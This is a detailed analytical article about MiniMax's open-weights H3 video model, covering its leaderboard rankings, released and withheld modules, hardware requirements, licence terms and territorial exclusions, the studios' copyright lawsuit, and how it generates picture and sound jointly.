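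In image-to-video with audio, H3's lead over Lightricks' LTX-2.5 Fast grew from 141 points on 24 August to 221 on 23 November, even though Artificial Analysis had switched to the lower-resolution H3. The new prompts in version 2.1 may have exposed weaknesses in LTX-2.5 Fast that the old ones hadn't, since the model itself probably hadn't become worse.

Pika H3 Flex and Hyperflow H3 are the only other open models near H3 on the November lists. Artificial Analysis does not name the model underneath either, but there is strong circumstantial evidence that both are built on H3. Both have H3 in their names and came out soon after MiniMax published the weights, Hyperflow H3 in September and Pika H3 Flex in October. They also scored within 35 points of H3, while the best Lightricks model was 185 points below Pika H3 Flex in text-to-video and 208 below Hyperflow H3 in image-to-video. It would be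 odd for two companies to reach H3's level independently within three months.

Pinggy states the connection directly for Utopai X. It also describes H3 Max as a version optimised by fal, a company that hosts AI models for developers. Artificial Analysis lists H3 Max under MiniMax's name. On 12 October, H3 and Utopai X held two of the top four places in text-to-video with audio. Two weeks later, H3 and H3 Max held two of the top six in image-to-video.

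None of these related models has clearly improved on the original. Utopai X was between 6 and 19 points ahead of H3 in October, too small a lead to show which is better. H3 Max was first in image-to-video with audio in Pinggy's October survey, but sixth on 26 October, 15 points behind H3. Pika H3 Flex was measurably worse than H3 in November, but it cost less than half as much through the API, so Pika may have accepted lower quality to make generation cheaper.

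If their names are a reliable guide, the two leading open models on each November list are based on the same 33-billion-parameter network, which MiniMax released. Without that release, the other companies near the top would rank much lower. Fewer developers can therefore build a leading open model than the number of open models near the top suggests.

Some boards had stronger independent open models. On 24 August, MAGI-2 Preview, which Artificial Analysis then marked as open weights, was sixth in image-to-video with audio with 1100 points, 84 fewer than H3 and 57 more than LTX-2.5 Fast. In image-to-video without sound, the best open model after H3 was a version of Nvidia's Cosmos3-Super with 1263 points. It was 102 points behind the leader, Gemini Omni Flash, and would have won about 36% of votes between the two. Even without H3, open models were much closer to the top on that board than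 in text-to-video with audio. If Sand.ai publishes the weights of the finished MAGI-2, the top open models will no longer all have the same origin.

### Rankings outside the Video Arena

MiniMax's H3 did less well on Arena, the separate voting platform. It was eighth in Arena's *text to video* ranking, with 1462 points after 7,648 votes. Its plausible places ran from sixth to ninth, so the votes did not support a place in the top three. The leader, a Google model, was 53 points ahead of H3, so H3 would win about 42% of votes against it.

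This ranking appears to date from about the first week of September, because it has an Alibaba model in third place with only 1,167 votes, and IT之家 reported that Wan 3.0 entered Arena's top three that week. IT之家's summary of Chinese models on the video board for 9–15 November, the week of MarkTechPost's ranking, named only the two Seedance models and Wan 3.0, in sixth to eighth place. H3 would have belonged in that summary if it had been level with them or higher, so it was probably ninth or lower.

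Wan 3.0 fell from third to eighth, but its range in September already extended down to seventh, so the fall is less dramatic than it looks. A new model's place is often several positions too high or too low until it has received more votes.

H3 had a better start in image-to-video. 钛媒体's *MiniMax H3 登顶开源社区第一* reported on 5 August that the model was first on Arena's image-to-video board. So Arena's users favoured H3 when it started from a picture, but not when it had to generate the whole scene from text.

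The two platforms also rank Google's models differently. Google's models took the first two places on Arena's September text-to-video board, while Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 tied for seventh in text-to-video with audio on the Video Arena in October. Part of the difference may be timing, because Wan 3.0 and Seedance 2.5 were still new in September. The voters and prompts also differ. Arena relies on its users, while the Video Arena uses a screened panel, judging hints and hard prompts, which could all favor a model that follows detailed instructions over one that makes an attractive clip from a simple request. We can't tell from the scores alone which of these differences matters most.

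Open language models trailed by a similar number of points on Arena in mid-November. Moonshot AI's open-weights Kimi K3.1 Pro was 41 points behind Google's leading model on the main text board, but it ranked only 24th because scores there were much closer together.

H3 won more clearly on SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark. It came first in the image-to-video ranking of 23 October with 71.46 points, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技. Alibaba's Wan 3.0 was the next Chinese model with 66.63. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 (64.63) and Kuaishou's Kling V3 Pro (64.06) shared third place because SuperCLUE treats differences of up to one point as ties. SuperCLUE includes foreign models only for reference and doesn't officially rank them, but H3 also outscored the best of them, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, which had 67.38.

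The total is the average of two parts. Wan 3.0 scored slightly higher in basic abilities, with 68.51 against H3's 67.10. H3 won because it scored 75.82 in practical applications, where Wan 3.0 scored 64.75.

SuperCLUE also gives a zero for every prompt a model can't complete. Seedance 2.5, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 and PixVerse V6 lost points this way because of restrictions on real people, limits on clip length or content moderation. A small share of zeros would be enough to change the order. If Seedance 2.5 failed to complete just under 10% of the test, its average on the rest would equal H3's overall score. For Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, the figure is about 6%. Both figures assume the missing prompts were of ordinary difficulty and carried equal weight. 快科技 doesn't list Wan 3.0 among its examples of affected models, so H3's lead of almost five points over Wan is better evidence of a difference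 in quality.

Artificial Analysis instead scores models on its editing boards only on the prompts they completed. This suits a comparison of finished clips. SuperCLUE's method better reflects the experience of a customer who needs a particular clip and gets nothing, but it also means that a model can rise in the ranking by refusing less, without producing better video.

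## What is open about MiniMax H3

H3 is more accurately described as "open weights" than as "open source", the term MiniMax uses. Open weights means only that people can download the trained parameters, whatever the licence says about using them. Open source is a much stricter standard. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the usual definition for software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, change and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must also publish the training code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system.

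H3 falls well short of this. The download contains no training data, and larger companies and everyone in four major markets need MiniMax's permission to use it. MiniMax published only one of the full system's three modules, but that module generates the picture and sound, and people can run it, train it further and build products on it.

### The three modules

MiniMax's model card, the technical description that comes with the weights, gives each module's role and its status at the August release:

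| Module | What it does | Availability in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H3-Context-IR | Rewrites the prompt and any reference files as a detailed script | MiniMax's API only |
| H3-Base | Generates 768p video with stereo sound from the script | Free download |
| H3-Regenerate-2K | Generates the clip again at 2K resolution | MiniMax's API only, release promised |

The "IR" in Context-IR stands for intermediate representation. In MiniMax's text-to-video sample, the module produced a script of more than 350 words for a ten-second scene on the bridge of a starship. The script describes the captain's hair and uniform, places a cut to a close-up at 4.5 seconds, and has separate passages for the sounds in the scene and the orchestral score. The module may fill in details the user has left out. If there are several reference files, it also specifies which one shows a person and which one supplies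 that person's voice.

MiniMax did not release Context-IR because the module depends on several hosted models and services. People who run H3-Base on their own machines can send their prompts to Context-IR through the API and generate the video locally from the script it returns, or they can write scripts in the same format themselves, following a guide that MiniMax published.

H3-Base comes in two versions. One works from text alone or from a first or last frame, and the other accepts up to 12 reference files. Both produce clips of 4 to 15 seconds and include everything needed to turn a finished script into a video file.

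MiniMax published a distilled version of the weights. Video models often make two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without it, and exaggerate the difference so that the clip follows the prompt more closely. MiniMax trained the released version to produce the exaggerated result in a single prediction. This saves about half the computation, but it can make a model harder to train further. Comfy, the company behind ComfyUI, a popular program for running image and video models locally, offers the undistilled weights only to customers with an annual enterprise agreement (*MiniMax commercial licensing*, 2026).

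H3-Regenerate-2K feeds the 768p clip back into H3 together with the original prompt and reference files, from which the model can recover small lettering or fine texture that an ordinary upscaler would have to guess. MiniMax said in August that it would release the module when it was ready. Users kept asking about it on Hugging Face, where the answer in the thread *H3-Regenerate-2K open weights?* was "Still working on it". When AlperKTS asked for a date in *Minimax H3 2K Upscaler?*, the reply was that MiniMax would release the module once the technology was stable.

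On 28 October, researchers from Nvidia and MIT published a substitute for MiniMax's unreleased module, according to 东方财富网's *一周两项开源成果，英伟达、Pika接连“深挖”MiniMaxH3*. The substitute, Open-H3-Regenerate-2K, uses H3 to regenerate low-resolution video at 2K or 4K, as 江 (2026) describes in *英伟达团队下场！国产视频模型开源，硅谷公司上门谈授权*. MiniMax apparently had still not released its own module by early December. In November the company published another open model, an image generator called H3 Image, which 爱范儿's *实测 MiniMax H3 Image* (2026) reviewed on the 11th. H3 Image does not supply either of the missing video modules.

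江 also confirms that Pika built Pika H3 Flex on H3, as the name suggested. Pika trained the model further so that it needs fewer steps to generate a clip and gives professional users more control. Pika needed the weights to do this, because an API customer can change the prompt but not the model.

H3 had 205 million downloads and 1,893 derived repositories by 6 December, according to DoNews' *MiniMax H3开源视频模型下载量破2.05亿* (2026), a machine-written brief on figures that MiniMax presented at an event. The repository count is the better measure of use, because most of the downloads were probably partial or automated requests. DoNews puts the recent rate at 26 downloads a second, and a full copy of H3-Base with its text encoder takes up about 130 gigabytes, so complete downloads at that rate would transfer more than three terabytes every second.

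### Whether the ranked system is the downloadable one

H3's rank in the Video Arena is based on clips that Artificial Analysis generated, possibly with the help of Context-IR. If so, the rank partly reflects software that nobody outside MiniMax can download.

Artificial Analysis tests models through publicly available hosted services, and it turns on prompt enhancement, the automatic rewriting of prompts, when a model's developer recommends it. MiniMax recommends it in the model card, calling Context-IR "critical to the quality of the final output" and strongly advising users to include it.

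MiniMax advises users either to include Context-IR or to build their own system by following the prompting guide. The advice is for people who run H3-Base themselves, so Artificial Analysis may not have read it as a recommendation about its own settings.

The setting may not matter much, because MiniMax's API probably runs Context-IR on every request. The model card says that matching the quality of the API's 2K video requires sending the prompt to Context-IR, generating the clip with a local copy of H3-Base, and sending the result to Regenerate-2K. Since reproducing the API's output takes all three modules, the API presumably uses all three. If Artificial Analysis generated its clips through MiniMax's API, which is the most likely route, the clips probably started from Context-IR scripts. Another company's service, running only the published weights, might have used the prompts unchanged.

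The Arena's current entry is labeled 768p, which is H3-Base's output resolution. This is good evidence that Regenerate-2K was not used for the October and November results. Artificial Analysis excludes upscaled versions from its editing boards, and similar reasoning may explain why it replaced August's 2K entry. The label doesn't show whether Context-IR was used, because Context-IR finishes before H3-Base generates the first frame. MiniMax's API returns both 768p and 2K clips, and the label doesn't show whether the API runs the distilled weights that people can download.

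It is harder to judge how much Context-IR helps on the Arena's prompts. They are already detailed and often specify the dialogue and camera moves, so the module has less to fill in than it would with a one-line request. Most of its work on reference files is also irrelevant, because text-to-video has none and image-to-video has only a starting picture. But MiniMax built H3-Base to work from scripts in a particular format, so a prompt in ordinary prose might get a worse result even with the same information. A local user could make up much of the difference by having a language model rewrite prompts according to the guide.

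The leading models on the October image-to-video board were so close together that even a small benefit from Context-IR could decide a place in the top three. If Context-IR were worth 20 points, meaning voters preferred clips made with it to clips made without it 53% of the time, H3-Base alone would have ranked seventh instead of first. At 50 points, or 57% of votes, it would have ranked eighth. H3's position among open models is much safer. It led Lightricks' best model by 221 points on the November image-to-video board, and H3-Base alone would lose that lead only if voters preferred the clips made with Context-IR 78% of the time.

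Artificial Analysis could settle part of the question by stating which service generated the H3 clips and whether that service rewrote the prompts. A better, more direct test would be to generate clips for the same prompts with the published weights, once from the raw prompts and once from scripts that follow the guide, and enter both versions in the Arena. If the votes were independent, about 2,400 votes between one of these versions and the current entry would give an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference in rating. Because Artificial Analysis does not test private installations, a company would first have to offer a public service that runs the model without rewriting prompts.

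Until then, the fairest description is that the Arena ranked H3 as a hosted service, in which the downloadable model generated the videos and a closed module probably wrote its scripts. Anyone can reproduce that arrangement by calling Context-IR from their own machine. But they then have to send their prompts and reference files to MiniMax and rely on the company to keep the service running, and avoiding both is one of the main reasons to download a model.

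### What it takes to run H3

About 13 billion of the 33 billion parameters in H3's main network belong to branches that adjust the network's behaviour as generation proceeds. The branches' outputs can be computed in advance and stored, so a computer that only generates video doesn't have to load the branches themselves. It loads only the other 20 billion or so parameters, which reduces the size from 66 gigabytes to 40. MiniMax published all 33 billion because people need them to train the model further.

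H3 also needs a text encoder to turn the script into numbers that the main network can use. MiniMax chose Qwen3-VL-32B, a complete vision and language model from Alibaba with about as many parameters as H3's own network. The encoder adds roughly 64 gigabytes, bringing the total to more than 100 gigabytes before counting the memory for the video itself. That is too much for even an 80-gigabyte data-centre graphics processor to hold at once, but the encoder is needed only before generation starts, so a program can unload it before loading the main network.

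MiniMax's deployment example splits the work across four graphics processors for speed, which is far more hardware than H3 needs. One user in the Hugging Face thread about the 2K module runs H3 on an RTX 4060 Ti, a consumer card with 8 gigabytes of memory, in a computer with 64 gigabytes of system memory. The user calls it slow but better than any other model available for local use. A card that small can't hold even the reduced network at full precision, so the software must be compressing the weights, moving them in and out of the card in pieces, or both.

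Volunteers and researchers did much of the work that made this possible. According to 江, Comfy's developers reduced the memory H3 needs; Salvatore Sanfilippo (antirez), the creator of the Redis database, wrote a version for Macs with Apple chips; and a group at the University of California, San Diego, made generation faster. The San Diego group's methods include sparse attention, which saves computation by comparing only some parts of a clip with each other. MiniMax trained H3 to use a form of sparse attention but left the code out of the August release and promised it for a later update.

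### The licence

MiniMax licenses H3 under its own MiniMax H3 Community License. Atlas Cloud's *MiniMax H3 Commercial Use License* explains the licence clause by clause, as it stood on 5 August. Atlas Cloud sells access to H3 through an API, so it benefits if running the weights looks troublesome, but the article quotes the important clauses directly, and other sources confirm the main ones.

Research and commercial use are free within the territory the licence covers. A user whose commercial products and services bring in more than $20 million a year needs prior written authorisation from MiniMax. Companies above that line can request authorisation, so The Decoder slightly overstates the restriction when it summarises it as a ban on their commercial use. A commercial product that uses H3 must display the model's name prominently in its interface. Users may not use H3 or its output to improve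 any other AI model.

The licence's most unusual term excludes the United States, the EU, the UK and South Korea, which it calls "Excluded Territories". In *People in the United States of America can't use this model according*, Shinku was puzzled by this because Hugging Face, which hosts the weights, is American. The exclusion covers finished videos as well as the weights. For example, the licence lets a studio in Singapore generate an advertisement on its own computers but not show it in Berlin.

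None of this applies to API customers, who accept a different contract. They can work from any country, whatever their revenue, and don't have to display H3's name. People who run the weights must defend MiniMax and cover its costs if their use of H3 leads to a claim by someone else. Under the API terms, MiniMax instead promises to defend the customer against patent and copyright claims, subject to several conditions, but not against claims over trademarks or a person's likeness. API customers do give up some confidentiality, because MiniMax may use their prompts and videos to improve its services.

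Atlas Cloud gives an example of where the trademark gap could matter. The prompt for one of MiniMax's demonstration clips named a well-known sportswear website as a style reference and included a photograph of a shoe. It did not ask for a logo, but H3 legibly drew Nike's swoosh and the name of the product line.

### MiniMax's reasons and the studios' lawsuit

On *Any License Question Ask here!*, a page of questions and answers on Hugging Face, MiniMax gives different reasons for excluding different markets. It excludes the United States because of copyright litigation with Hollywood studios. It excludes the EU, the UK and South Korea because their rules on AI-generated video, especially on the use of people's likenesses, are still changing. MiniMax says it could have waited for all of these questions to be settled or released the weights now for a limited territory, and that the exclusions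 mean "not yet" rather than "not ever".

MiniMax argues that the API can stay available everywhere because the company runs the servers and can apply safeguards there. It has no such control over a model that people have downloaded and modified.

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax on 16 September 2025, accusing it of pirating their intellectual property, according to Bloomberg Law's *Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. Sue Chinese AI Startup MiniMax* (2025). The lawsuit concerns Hailuo AI, MiniMax's earlier video and image service. The studios object to the use of their films in training and to videos and images that show their characters. On 22 May 2026, Judge Stanley Blumenfeld of the federal court in California refused MiniMax's request to dismiss the case, according to MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026). Atlas Cloud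 dates the ruling to 26 May, but Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026) reported it on 23 May.

The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) summarises Judge Blumenfeld's reasoning. The defendants, a Shanghai company and its Singapore affiliate Nanonoble, argued that an American court had no authority over them. Blumenfeld disagreed because they had applied to register MINIMAX as a US trademark. He found that the studios' sample images made it plausible that Hailuo readily produces infringing pictures. He also let the studios pursue MiniMax for infringement by its users, because the company had advertised Hailuo with images of the studios' superheroes and paid Instagram users to do the same.

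At this stage a judge decides only whether the accusations, if true, would amount to a valid claim, so the ruling does not establish that MiniMax infringed anything. The case was still open in August, and no judgment or settlement had become public by early December.

The ruling helps to explain why MiniMax was careful with H3. Nanonoble, which licenses the weights, is one of the two defendants. If it had invited Americans to download a model that can draw the same characters without a filter, the studios might have argued that this was another way of encouraging infringement. MiniMax is still subject to the court despite the exclusion, since the judge relied on the trademark application, and the company still sells H3 to Americans through the API.

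H3 may not have solved the problem behind the lawsuit. VN.ai, a startup that checks AI models for copyright infringement, tested 15 models for a report and found that H3 broke its brand-safety standards in 55% of image-to-video tests. Those standards concern famous characters in unsuitable scenes, such as violent ones. Фильм Про covered the report in October in *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий*.

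MiniMax's explanation for the American exclusion is also credible because the United States, where the studios are suing it, is the only market it added to those Tencent had already excluded. Tencent's licence for HunyuanVideo, an earlier open-weights model, excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea. 电脑商情在线's *由于版权问题，MiniMax H3被迫取消欧美地区开源* (2026) reports that Ryan Lee, MiniMax's head of developer relations, gave the same explanation on X, and concludes that the motive was legal, not geopolitical.

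The exclusions are also good for business, though MiniMax does not give this as a reason. They send customers in several of the world's richest markets to the API or to a paid licence, and 江 describes the reserved territories as part of how MiniMax makes money from an open model. The business benefit is probably a side effect, because the $20 million limit already applies to the customers most able to pay, and excluding American hobbyists earns MiniMax very little.

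Developers objected as soon as the licence appeared. One wrote in reply to MiniMax's answers that the company had promoted H3 to the open-model community as an open-weights release without making clear that much of that community could not legally use it. Another asked whether researchers in the excluded countries needed a formal licence just to publish example videos. A third doubted that the exclusion would affect anyone but companies, because nothing stopped individuals from downloading the files. However, 电脑商情在线 reported that some users could no longer download the model in the normal way.

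People in the excluded markets can apply for a licence. MiniMax says it reviews each applicant's plans and checks for suitable safeguards, but when a user asked about the form, a MiniMax representative answered that "apply will auto get access". If approval is automatic, the exclusion is mainly a registration requirement. MiniMax gets the applicant's name and a promise to comply with local law, which might help it in court, but it doesn't get the control it said it needed. The form also required a company name, so it was unclear how a hobbyist without a company could complete it.

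On 4 November, nine days before MarkTechPost published its ranking, 江 still listed the same revenue limit and four exclusions. But by 1 September, companies that didn't qualify under these terms could buy a licence for local commercial use in every country from Comfy, MiniMax's only official reseller. Comfy's professional tier covers up to ten people for a fixed monthly fee that it doesn't publish. Comfy suggests that anyone who uses H3 locally for commercial work needs such a licence, which is misleading because smaller companies in the covered territory already have that right for free.

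Larger American organisations negotiated with MiniMax. The Nvidia project operates under a MiniMax licence, according to 江, who adds that businesses often want technical help and custom development as well as legal permission. The US government could also restrict American users. In November, the Republican chairs of two House committees called the spread of Chinese open-weights models a security risk and recommended barring the models from federal contract work, as The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

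### Licences of other open video models

Alibaba released Wan 2.1 and 2.2 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source software licence. It allows anyone in any country to use a model commercially, change it and sell access to it, mainly on the condition that they keep the copyright notices. Even these models lack the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative asks for.

When Lightricks published the weights of LTX-2 in January 2026, it made them free for companies with less than $10 million in annual revenue and required larger ones to buy a licence. That limit is half of MiniMax's, so a company with $15 million in revenue would have to pay for LTX-2 but could use H3 for free in Singapore or Brazil. In the United States or the EU, it would need permission for both.

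Sand.ai released MAGI-1, its open model from 2025, under the Apache 2.0 licence. If it uses the same licence when it publishes MAGI-2, American and European companies of any size will be able to run a model near the top of the image-to-video ranking on their own computers without asking Sand.ai for permission.

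## How picture and sound are generated together

In the November ranking, native audio was also treated as a standard feature of any good model. Native audio is sound that a video model generates in the same run as the picture. The alternative is to use two models in sequence, where the first makes a silent video and the second, such as MMAudio or ThinkSound, generates a soundtrack for it.

In a chain, the picture is final before work on the sound begins, so the sound can't influence it. If an actor's mouth stops moving after two seconds, the spoken line has to fit into two seconds. A model that generates both together can let the actor speak for longer. The SII-OpenMOSS Team's *MOVA* (2026), which introduced an open model with native audio, argues that chains also cost more and accumulate errors from stage to stage.

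Chains are more convenient for revising a clip, though, because a user who dislikes the sound can generate it again and keep the picture. H3 outputs a single stereo track with the voices, effects and music mixed together, so an editor can't simply turn down the music.

H3 accepts audio as input and also has native audio. In one example on MiniMax's model card, the user supplies a recorded voice, and H3 generates new sound in which a character speaks with a similar voice. Some other tools accept audio but don't generate any. They animate a portrait to match its lips to an uploaded recording, which is the only sound in the result.

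Outsiders can check whether audio is native only if the developer publishes the model. H3's weights contain one network that produces both picture and sound. A closed service that returns a clip with sound could be running two models one after the other, and its users wouldn't know. A place on one of Artificial Analysis' boards with audio shows that a service returns sound, but not how it generates the sound.

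### Dialogue, effects, ambience and music

Dialogue is the hardest kind of sound for a video model because the words have to be right, the voice has to suit the speaker, and the lips have to match the speech. An effect such as a footstep has to start when the foot lands, but many different sounds would be acceptable. Ambience, such as rain or the hum of a room, has to suit the place but rarely has to match a particular moment. Background music mainly has to suit the mood.

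Music is much harder to generate when someone on screen is playing it. *MiniMax-H3 on 8×H200* (2026) is a speed test from LMSYS, the organisation that hosts the SGLang project (open-source software for running AI models). In one of its prompts, three cats march into a bedroom and play a short tune on tiny brass instruments. The background-music field in H3's script for this prompt contains only "N/A", because the tune is part of the scene and has to match the cats' movements. Another prompt, for a rainy city at night, specifies a slow electronic score in the same field. An editor who plans to add music later can presumably enter "N/A" there too, which avoids part of the problem with the mixed track.

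According to MiniMax's launch statement, earlier research mostly treated voice, effects and music as separate fields, but H3 learned all of them together. Its training also included audio-only tasks, such as generating audio from text or editing a recording. MiniMax promises stable dialogue in 11 languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish.

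### How H3-Base works

H3-Base, the module that MiniMax released, mostly operates on latents, which are compressed versions of picture and sound. It converts between latents and ordinary media with autoencoders, which are pairs of neural networks, one that compresses the data and one that restores it.

The visual autoencoder reduces height and width by a factor of 16 each and time by a factor of about 4. It stores 24 numbers at each remaining position. H3-Base then joins each two-by-two square of positions into one token, the unit its main network processes. Each token therefore covers 32 by 32 pixels over about four frames.

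The audio autoencoder uses the same network to process the left and right channels separately. It turns each second of a channel, 32,000 samples, into 40 latent steps, so one step covers 25 milliseconds. This sample rate can't represent frequencies above 16 kHz. Young listeners can hear somewhat higher than that, but speech lies almost entirely below it.

H3 represents the script with numbers taken from the 50th layer of its text encoder, Qwen3-VL, rather than with text the encoder generates. If the user supplies a starting picture, it goes through both the text encoder and the visual autoencoder. This presumably gives the main network information about both what the picture shows and exactly how it looks. A reference recording goes only through the audio autoencoder.

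H3-Base generates the new latents by diffusion, a method that starts from random noise and removes it gradually. During training, developers add noise to the latents of real clips, and the network learns to undo it. In the common flow-based version, which H3's settings follow, a noisy latent is

x_σ = (1 − σ)x + σε

where x is the clean latent, ε is pure noise, and σ is the noise level, between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict ε − x, the direction from the clean clip towards the noise. To make a new clip, the software begins with pure noise at σ = 1 and repeatedly takes a small step in the opposite direction until it reaches σ = 0. H3's standard schedule has 49 steps, and each one runs the entire main network.

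That network is a Transformer, the type of network that also underlies chatbots. It processes the text, sound and picture tokens in one long sequence, and its attention layers let each token draw on information from all the others. Diffusers' *Add MiniMax-H3 (#14355)*, a record of changes to a widely used code library for diffusion models, states that attention in H3 runs over the whole sequence without a mask, so nothing blocks sound tokens from using picture tokens or the reverse. The patch with an actor's lips and the emerging sound of a "p" can therefore adapt to each other at every step.

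Sound and picture share nearly all of the network's layers. MiniMax gave each its own parameters only where data enters and leaves the network and in the branches that adjust the network to the noise level.

The network also has to identify which sounds and patches belong to the same moment. H3 gives tokens a position in time, height and width. It encodes this position in the attention layers by rotating pairs of numbers through angles that depend on it. When attention compares two tokens, the effect of the rotations depends only on the difference between their positions. A voice and a mouth at the same moment have a time difference of zero, whether they occur at 4.5 seconds or 9, so the network can apply what it has learned about speech anywhere in the clip. The position codes only establish which tokens are simultaneous, and H3 has to learn from its training clips what should happen at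 the same time.

Picture and sound lose their noise on different schedules. vLLM's deployment recipe, from another open-source project for running AI models, gives the picture a "shift" of 12 and the sound a shift of 3. The usual formula for a shift s is

σ′ = sσ / (1 + (s − 1)σ)

and it reproduces the recipe's statement that the picture's noise level stays above 0.97 for the first 14 steps. Halfway through the schedule, the formula gives a noise level of 0.92 for the picture and 0.75 for the sound. It would be tempting to conclude that H3 settles the soundtrack first and fits the picture to it. But neighbouring patches of video repeat much of the same information, so a scene can remain recognisable under noise that would bury a soundtrack. The two schedules probably keep picture and sound at a similar stage.

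H3 generates picture and sound with one network, so shortcuts that speed it up affect both. One shortcut is to reuse results from an earlier step instead of recalculating them, and LMSYS points out that a reused step covers picture and sound alike. MiniMax warns in its deployment guide that an optional add-on, which cuts the example workflow from 20 steps to 8, can reduce the quality of both motion and audio. The loss in sound quality is hard to judge from published tests. LMSYS measured how closely its faster settings reproduced the original frames but not the original sound, and SGLang states in its H3 guide that its similarity measures cover only video.

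According to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, ByteDance's earlier work generated audio and video in parallel, synchronised streams, and Seedance 2.0 moved to joint generation in a unified system. Parallel streams still count as native audio because they are generated at the same time. Each stream can specialise in its own medium, but the streams have to exchange information to stay in time, whereas H3's tokens have access to each other in every attention layer.

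ByteDance hasn't disclosed Seedance 2.0's architecture, so it's unclear whether "unified" means a single sequence like H3's. MiniMax also moved towards a simpler design. It still considered the architecture of its earlier model, Hailuo 02, efficient, but abandoned it because using it for many tasks and media would have made the model too complicated.

### The tokens in a ten-second clip

Sound adds very little to the data that H3's main network processes. At H3's native widescreen size of 1344 by 768 pixels, a latent frame is 42 tokens wide and 24 high, for a total of 1,008 tokens.

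A request for ten seconds at 24 frames a second produces 243 frames instead of 240 because H3 accepts only certain frame counts. These become more than the 61 latent frames, or about 61,500 tokens, that dividing 243 by 4 would give. According to SGLang's guide, 345 frames become 102 latent frames, while dividing by 4 would give about 86. The higher count would fit an autoencoder that turns each block of 17 frames into five latent frames, one for the first frame and four for the other 16.

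On that basis, 243 frames consist of 14 full blocks and a remainder of 5 frames, which become 72 latent frames:

72 × 1,008 = 72,576 picture tokens

The sound has 40 steps a second in each of two channels:

40 × 2 × 10.125 = 810 sound tokens

The same calculation for a five-second request gives 37,296 picture tokens and 414 sound tokens, or 37,710 in total. When LMSYS tested a five-second clip, it counted 4,722 tokens on each of eight processors, or 37,776 in total. The extra 66 tokens would be a short prompt and some padding, so the block structure is very likely right.

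Ten seconds of sound take up fewer tokens than one latent frame of picture, which covers about a seventh of a second. Sound makes up 1.1% of the combined picture and sound tokens. Attention compares tokens in pairs, so including sound increases its computation by about 2%. Most of the other computation increases by about 1%.

Converting the sound latents back into a waveform also takes little compute. In a speed test by vLLM (2026) on eight Nvidia B300 processors, H3 decoded the picture in 0.95 seconds and the sound in 0.055 seconds. The audio autoencoder takes up about 0.6 gigabytes, compared with 10 gigabytes for the visual one.

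Computing cost can't explain why video models went so long without generating sound. According to *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*, xAI sells video with sound for the same price as a rival model that generates silent video. The main difficulties are more likely to be finding training data and synchronising sound with picture.

A model learns how sound relates to picture from clips in which the two belong together, but in many videos they don't. A travel video may have a pop song over it, and the lips in a dubbed film don't match the words. Developers have to remove such clips or describe them well enough that the model doesn't learn to mismatch sound and picture.

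MiniMax considers its work on descriptions among the most important parts of H3's development. Its launch statement says the descriptions had to cover video and audio together, and that the relation between the two becomes more complicated when a clip has several shots. For most of the source material, MiniMax's software generated around 100,000 tokens of analysis and condensed them into a description of about 4,000. That effort is far out of proportion to the 1% of tokens that sound adds to a clip. MiniMax hasn't published the data, so nobody else can test how much the descriptions improved the sound.

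The small number of sound tokens may be a problem in training. If every token counted equally, sound would account for about 1% of the total error that training minimizes, so the network could improve considerably overall while its sound remained poor. Developers can give sound more weight, but too much would presumably harm the picture. MiniMax says that finding the right mixture of data types was key, but it doesn't say how it weighted the errors.

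Synchronisation is hard partly because the picture's latents are coarse in time. Each latent frame spans five or six steps of sound, long enough for a speaker to close and open their lips for a "b". The latent therefore has to encode movement within that time, and the visual decoder has to put the closed lips in the right video frame. Lip movements could be slightly wrong even if the main network matched every sound to the right latent frame.

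### How widespread native audio is

Artificial Analysis' boards without audio are a good test of whether sound had become standard, because silent models can compete there on equal terms. Runway's silent Gen-4.5 still led text-to-video in December 2025, but by 16 June 2026, the top five text-to-video models on the board without audio also appeared on the board with audio. The same was true of the top five image-to-video models on 24 August.

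H3, Wan 3.0, Seedance 2.5, FLUX 3 Max and Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, the leaders of October and November, also had places on leaderboards with audio. So did the two models built on H3, Pika H3 Flex and Hyperflow H3.

The table below lists the earliest model with sound from each of ten developers. The entries for Veo 3 and Wan 2.5 come from a benchmark of models from 2025, and the rest come from the Artificial Analysis boards. A developer may have offered sound earlier in a model that these rankings no longer list or never included.

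| Developer | Earliest listed model with sound | Release | Leading model in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Veo 3 | 2025 | Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 |
| Alibaba | Wan 2.5 | 2025 | Wan 3.0 |
| OpenAI | Sora 2 Pro | September 2025 | None, since OpenAI closed the API |
| Lightricks | LTX-2 | October 2025 | LTX-2.5 |
| ByteDance | Seedance 1.5 pro | December 2025 | Seedance 2.5 |
| Kuaishou | Kling 2.6 Pro | January 2026 | Kling 3.0 |
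| xAI | Grok Imagine | January 2026 | Grok Imagine Video 1.5 |
| MiniMax | H3 | July 2026 | H3 |
| Sand.ai | MAGI-2 Preview | August 2026 | MAGI-2 |
| Black Forest Labs | FLUX 3 Max | October 2026 | FLUX 3 Max |

Seven of the ten had a model with sound by the end of January 2026, so gen-ai.news was right that native audio had become a baseline expectation by November, but most of the change had happened the previous winter. MiniMax was late, because Lightricks had released weights for a model with sound half a year before H3.

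A few models are still ranked only without sound. Runway's Gen-4.5 was not on the June or August board with audio, and Nvidia's Cosmos3-Super was missing from the August one. Their absence doesn't prove that they can't make sound, since Artificial Analysis may not have tested them with audio.

Older open models are a more common exception. Wan 2.2 generates silent video, so people who choose it for its permissive licence need another model if they want sound.

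### How good the sound is

*VABench*, a benchmark of video models with sound, compared three systems that generate picture and sound jointly (Veo 3, Sora 2 and Wan 2.5) with six chains, in which a second model adds sound to a silent clip. The chains paired each of three video models (Kling 2.5 Turbo, Seedance 1.0 Lite and Wan 2.2) with either MMAudio or ThinkSound.

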